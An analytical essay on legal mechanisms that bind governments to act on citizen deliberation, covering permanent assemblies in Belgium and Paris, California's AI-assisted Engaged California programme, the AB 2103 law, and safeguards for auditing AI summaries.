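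Consultation can make an authoritarian government more popular with some citizens but not others. Rory Truex (2017), in *Consultative Authoritarianism and Its Limits*, told randomly chosen Chinese internet users about online portals for commenting on draft laws. Less educated people became more satisfied with the government, but better-educated people did not.

Control over the results matters as much as control over the discussion. In the earlier example of hidden support within a coalition, an anonymous ballot led to reform because all ten members saw that seven were in favour. If the leader alone had seen the result, the leader could have offered one or two of the seven something they wanted, and the others would still have thought they were alone. AI that summarises millions of complaints would give rulers this kind of private knowledge much more easily.

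## Laws that oblige governments to act on deliberation

Governments that consult the public are usually free to ignore the results. Laws can restrict that freedom, and the table ranks five kinds of legal obligation from weakest to strongest.

| Legal tie | What an incumbent who objects has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Nothing | California's deliberation programme |
| Duty to reply | Give reasons | East Belgium's citizens' council; Taiwan's Join petitions |
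| Duty to hold a vote | Vote no in public | Brussels' deliberative committees |
| Automatic referendum | Persuade voters to reject the proposal | Florida's Constitution Revision Commission |
| Binding decision | Go to court, or change the law behind it | Michigan's redistricting commission |

Publication alone adds little to p, the electoral risk of blocking a reform. If the government must reply, opponents can quote its reply at the next election, but a competent ministry can usually find a plausible reason for refusing. A duty to vote is harder to evade because legislators can't let the proposal lapse without a decision, and voters can see who opposed it.

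Suppose that V = 100, and that p is 0.01 if a recommendation is merely public, 0.03 if the incumbent has to explain a refusal and 0.08 if it has to vote no. The expected loss from refusing is then 1, 3 or 8. An incumbent that would lose 10 from the reform refuses in all three cases. One that would lose 5 accepts the reform only if refusing requires a vote.

Automatic referendums and binding decisions remove the government's veto rather than raise the political penalty for using it. If a reform would leave an incumbent government 10 units worse off and voters have a 50% chance of passing it, the government expects to lose 5 units whatever it thinks of the proposal. It can still campaign against the reform or set a high threshold for passage in advance, as British Columbia's government did.

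A government can also try to control who makes the proposals. Florida's Constitution Revision Commission meets every 20 years and can put constitutional amendments on the ballot without the legislature's consent, but the governor and the leaders of the legislature appoint 33 of its 37 members. In 2018 voters approved all seven of the commission's amendments that reached the ballot, including one that bans elected officials from lobbying for six years after they leave office.

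### Permanent assemblies in East Belgium, Brussels and Paris

Belgium's German-speaking Community has about 80,000 residents and a parliament of 25 members. In February 2019 all the parliament's parties voted to create a permanent Citizens' Council. The council's 24 members serve for 18 months, choose subjects and call citizens' assemblies of 25 to 50 people to discuss them. The parliament must debate the recommendations with the participants. Its committee and the responsible minister must then say how they will carry out each recommendation or why they won't, and the council checks what happens afterwards.

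Assemblies there have discussed nursing care, inclusive schools and affordable housing, among other subjects. Politicians have accepted many of their recommendations at least in part, although some matched plans the politicians already had. The council's most unusual power is its control of the agenda, so a government can't avoid a subject by not raising it. But the subject has to fall within the Community's own powers.

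The Brussels regional parliament changed its rules of procedure in December 2019 to allow deliberative committees, in which 45 randomly selected residents sit with 15 members of parliament. Residents can propose a subject through a petition with 1,000 signatures. Both groups vote on each recommendation, but the residents' votes are only advisory because Belgium's constitution reserves the decision for elected members. Members who reject a recommendation that the residents supported have to explain why, and parliament later reports on the follow-up to the recommendations.

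The first committee made 43 recommendations on 5G mobile networks in 2021. Two years later the region raised its radiation limits so that operators could introduce 5G. An earlier regional government had already agreed with the operators in 2018 to raise the limits, so the committee probably influenced the conditions more than the decision.

The Paris Citizens' Assembly, which the city council created in 2021, has 100 randomly selected members. It can question the city government, choose the theme of the participatory budget and draft a "citizens' bill" for the council. In July 2024 the council adopted the first such bill, which contained 20 measures on homelessness. Of the three cases, this is the clearest example of an elected chamber passing a permanent assembly's own text, though the council could have rejected it.

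A permanent body should be harder to ignore than a one-off national assembly, because a minister who dismisses its advice will have to face the body again the following year. Creating each of these bodies was a modest institutional reform, but their best-known recommendations concern policy and would not have caused the politicians who considered them to lose their seats.

### The wildfire pilot in California

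California began using AI-assisted deliberation without any legal obligation to act on the results. The state launched Engaged California in February 2025 to consult people affected by the previous month's Eaton and Palisades fires in Los Angeles. The state's Office of Data and Innovation invited more than 3,000 residents to take part online.

Participants first rated the importance of ten topics and wrote comments. Staff used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, to look for themes in them, according to Engaged California's *Surfacing top issues for rebuilding LA*. They worded the prompts in several ways and focused on answers that kept coming up, which is a sensible check on the model and takes little effort. Engaged California's *LA aligns on recovery plans* reports that experts in policy and disaster relief then used generative AI to turn 1,289 comments into 19 policy options.

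The state now calls these 19 options "recommendations for government action", but they were the proposals on which participants voted. The final action plan contains only the five most popular:

- burying power lines
- improving the water supply for firefighting
- strengthening emergency communications
- compiling a guide to financial support
- assigning staff to help people with building permits

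Participants cast 3,977 votes, or about 209 per option. That is a useful amount of advice from fire survivors, but a small basis for claims about what people in Los Angeles want. Burying power lines had average support of 92%, but the option did not settle who should pay for infrastructure, which residents had disagreed about in earlier comments.

The Office of Data and Innovation's *LA wildfire survivors align on action plan to rebuild* lists many government actions on the five priorities, including $3 billion in federal assistance and loans, more than $100 million in mortgage relief and faster building permits. The list shows that governments worked on what residents cared about, but not that they did so because of the vote. For example, Governor Gavin Newsom signed the order to speed up burying power lines in March 2025, the same month participants began to comment. The best case for influence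 may be the rental assistance in the county's recovery fund, since renters asked officials not to leave them out.

In *The Promise and Potential of Engaged California*, Weinberg (2025) praised the pilot's speed and civility but thought short written exchanges were too shallow for difficult trade-offs. Weinberg also wanted more representative recruitment and a formal role for recommendations, for instance as the basis for legislation. These criticisms come from a sympathetic observer, since Weinberg is a scholar at Carnegie California, which helps the state develop the programme.

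### State employees and their 2,600 ideas

In the second round, the state asked its employees how to make government more efficient. The Office of Data and Innovation announced the round in *California to engage 247,000 state employees to create new innovations*. Over ten weeks in 2025, 1,469 people took part, about 0.6% of those invited. They left 2,477 comments containing more than 2,600 ideas, according to the office's *State employees share ideas on making California government more efficient* (2026).

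The Office of Data and Innovation's *How we used AI to lift the voices of California state employees* describes how staff used a language model during the round to ask questions about incoming comments, such as how often people mentioned training. Afterwards, to rank the most popular solutions, they prompted a model to extract a problem and a solution from each comment. The comments were too long and varied for the team to count the results reliably, so it gave up on the ranking.

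Researchers sorted a random sample of comments by hand and drew up 10 themes and 65 subthemes, which an AI model then applied to the rest. When the model could not classify a comment, it sometimes gave it all 65 subthemes. Staff improved the prompt and labelled the remaining difficult cases themselves.

Processing the comments proved easier than acting on them. Thai, Vang and Yan report in *Turning Engaged California ideas into future state projects* that the state had no shared way to review the ideas. They and other state employees on a fellowship created a framework for weighing public value, readiness and effort. The fellowship is now applying this approach in a project to update documents for small businesses and businesses owned by disabled veterans. An earlier group of fellows explored a shared portal for state grants, which addressed a similar complaint about repetitive forms. These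 projects are sensible, but they are a small result so far from more than 2,600 ideas.

### The statewide round on AI and work

In May 2026 Newsom opened the programme to every Californian and asked how AI was affecting their work and what the state should do. California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026) set out two phases. A questionnaire ran until 2 July, according to Engaged California's *Impact of AI on work* (2026), and small groups then met online. The Office of Data and Innovation chose group members by lottery from people who had volunteered, so the draw could not correct for any differences between volunteers and other Californians.

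As in the employees' round, AI helped staff question the comments and sort them for the final report, according to GovTech, an American magazine on government technology.

More than 2,700 people took part, according to Engaged California's *What we heard*. The state published the results on 13 October. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three themes with the most support: holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how AI can be used safely. These themes are broad enough for legislators with very different bills to cite them.

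The timing also limited what Newsom could do. CalMatters' *On AI, Newsom gives labor only some of what it demanded* (2026) reported that Newsom had until 30 September to act on bills from his final scheduled legislative session. The report on the deliberation appeared two weeks after that deadline. The California Governor's Office (2026) had promised in May that the results would inform work under an executive order on AI, which doesn't require new legislation. But the October announcement included no new measure based on the findings, and the next governor will make most of the decisions.

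### What AB 2103 requires

AB 2103, a bill by Assembly member Jacqui Irwin, will give Engaged California a legal basis from 1 January 2027. Newsom signed it on 19 September 2026, and it became Chapter 332 of that year's statutes. The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 2103* (2026), contains no duty to adopt a recommendation and doesn't oblige agencies or legislators to answer one.

Only the leader of either legislative chamber or the Secretary of Government Operations can choose a topic for deliberation. Residents have no right to propose one. The topic must be "actionable", meaning that decisions could reasonably follow from it. This is a fair test for a road or a benefit, but an incumbent could use it to exclude an electoral reform by arguing that the legislature would never pass it.

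The office has to run a deliberation only if the legislature funds the programme, a state body with money to spare pays for it, or the governor has proclaimed a state of emergency. Legislators who dislike the programme can therefore restrict it by withholding funds, without repealing the law.

Each February the office must tell the legislature's joint budget committee what participants recommended and whether the changes would need new laws or money. It must also say whether the state implemented earlier recommendations and whether they helped. This is the most valuable provision because it covers results as well as the government's response. The original bill mentioned "agency responses" among the things a report could include, but the final list of required items omits them.

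**Funders.** Outside organisations that give money are barred from helping to choose a topic or taking part in the deliberation. The ban doesn't clearly cover supplying software or advising on its design. It also exempts state agencies, so an agency could pay for a discussion of its own programme.

The office reports on itself, and the governor can dismiss its director. An opinion piece in CalMatters (2026) shows why self-reporting could be a problem. Another California law requires the state to list its high-risk AI systems, and the first list contained none. When the writers requested the underlying data, they received a spreadsheet with the word "no" beside each agency.

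### Safeguards for the software

The value of requiring a government to act on a summary depends on how good the summary is. AI makes omissions and manipulation easier. Four safeguards could help outsiders detect them, but AB 2103 requires little of what these safeguards involve.

| Safeguard | What it allows | What AB 2103 requires |
|---|---|---|
| Open code and prompts | Anyone can rerun the analysis | Only an explanation of which platform the office used and why |
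| Independent audits | Experts can test for errors and lost minority views | Nothing |
| Public ownership | The state can keep and inspect the system if a supplier leaves | The office must design, operate and maintain the platform |
| Traceable summaries | Participants can check what became of their comments | The office must identify the data and its source |

Engaged California's staff have done more than the law requires. They published sample prompts from the wildfire round, and they keep the prompts and model versions from the employees' round in a controlled archive. But even with all the prompts, outsiders couldn't repeat the wildfire analysis through Anthropic's service, because the company has retired the model used, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A model with downloadable weights would solve that problem, provided somebody kept a copy.

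Simple audits don't need many people. If AI mislabels 5% of comments, a check of 100 random ones has only a 0.6% chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) of missing the problem. Errors that affect a small group are harder to find. Suppose 2% of participants write in Spanish and the software misrepresents half of their comments. The overall error rate is then 1%, and the same check would miss the problem 37% of the time. Auditors therefore need to sample extra comments from minority groups.

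In the 2026 article, Weinberg argues that the main constraint on AI-assisted deliberation is institutional capacity, since the tools already exist. Public bodies lack technical staff, write loose contracts, and often waive or neglect their right to inspect a supplier's algorithms. These tools have no international certification, unlike election technology. Weinberg proposes independent tests of whether software preserves minority views as well as human analysts do, and a ban on tools that fail. Participants would also see and correct AI summaries before officials received them.

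The employees' round supports part of this argument, because California had engineers who could catch a model's mistakes but no process for deciding what to do with the ideas. But a lack of capacity can't explain every failure. Even if a ministry has excellent auditors and summarizes a reform accurately, its minister may still intend to block it.

### Why nobody opposed the bill

AB 2103 passed the Assembly 72–0 in May and the Senate 37–0 in August. The Assembly then accepted the Senate's changes 79–0. In April, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2103* (2026) recorded support from civic groups and two technology industry associations and no opposition.

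One explanation, consistent with the bill's history, is that it took little power from anyone. The first version would have reduced legislators' control by letting the director of the Office of Data and Innovation choose the topics and by giving the programme continuous funding outside the annual budget. Before the bill reached a floor vote, the committee proposed a role for legislative leaders in choosing topics and removed the continuous funding. According to the California Assembly's *AB 2103* (2026), the office also expected to absorb its own costs, although a Senate committee later called them major.

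This is suggestive but not conclusive, because uncontroversial bills often pass unanimously and some members may simply have liked the idea. Nobody proposed a version with a duty to reply or an automatic referendum, so there is no vote to compare this one with. East Belgium's parliament accepted a duty to reply without opposition, which suggests that legislators will tolerate a somewhat stronger tie.

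### A law that binds incumbents needs their consent

The strongest legal obligations to act on deliberation would help most with reforms that incumbents want to block. But a law that creates such an obligation is itself an institutional reform, and those same incumbents have to pass it.

Suppose a large party is deciding whether to create a citizens' body that can call referendums. It expects the body to propose four reforms over ten years. One in four would cause the party a loss of 10 if passed, and voters would pass half of them. The party's expected loss is 4 × 0.25 × 0.5 × 10 = 5. With V = 100, it will refuse to create the body unless refusing adds at least five percentage points to its chance of losing office. An increase that large is unlikely, because few voters choose a party for its views on consultation procedures.

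One advantage of a general procedure over a specific reform is that parties don't know in advance whom it will hurt. A small party may expect to gain from it as often as it loses. The largest parties have less reason for optimism because the present rules already favour them.

Incumbents have nevertheless accepted or failed to stop rules that weakened them, in at least four kinds of circumstances.

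**A crisis** can make it more dangerous for a government to refuse a reform than to accept it. In June 1987, mass protests led South Korea's military-backed government to accept direct presidential elections. The ruling party's candidate, Roh Tae-woo, won that December with less than 37% of the vote because the opposition had split, so the reform hurt the party less than it might have feared. Iceland's banking crisis led to a draft constitution, but it did not put this kind of pressure on the parties that took office in 2013.

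A party that expects to lose office may want rules that protect the losers, but a reform that suits only the departing government may not last. France's Socialists introduced proportional representation in 1985 because they faced defeat in the 1986 parliamentary election. The right won only a narrow majority under the new system and restored the old one within months.

**Delayed effect** lets current politicians leave a law's burdens to their successors. In 2014 France's National Assembly banned members of parliament from also serving as mayors, although holding both posts was common and useful to them. The Senate objected, but the Assembly overruled it. Deputies could keep both posts until the 2017 election, and the majority elected that year left the ban in place.

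**A citizens' initiative** bypasses the legislature. In Michigan, a volunteer group held 33 town hall meetings in 33 days to ask people how the state should draw its electoral districts. It then collected more than 425,000 signatures for a constitutional amendment, which 61% of voters approved in 2018. A commission of 13 randomly selected applicants (four Democrats, four Republicans and five people from neither party) now draws the districts. Its maps take effect without a vote in the legislature, but courts can reject them, as a federal court did with 13 Detroit-area districts in 2023.

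The ballot initiative is the most promising route for AI-assisted deliberation, because a campaign could use deliberation to test and improve a proposal before collecting signatures. Californians could try this with Engaged California. An initiative could require the government to respond to the results of a deliberation or hold a vote on them, and legislators normally can't amend an initiative statute without voter approval. But voters can also undo such protections. In 2010 they gave an independent commission the power to draw California's congressional districts, and in November 2025 they replaced the commission's map with one from the legislature through the 2030 election.
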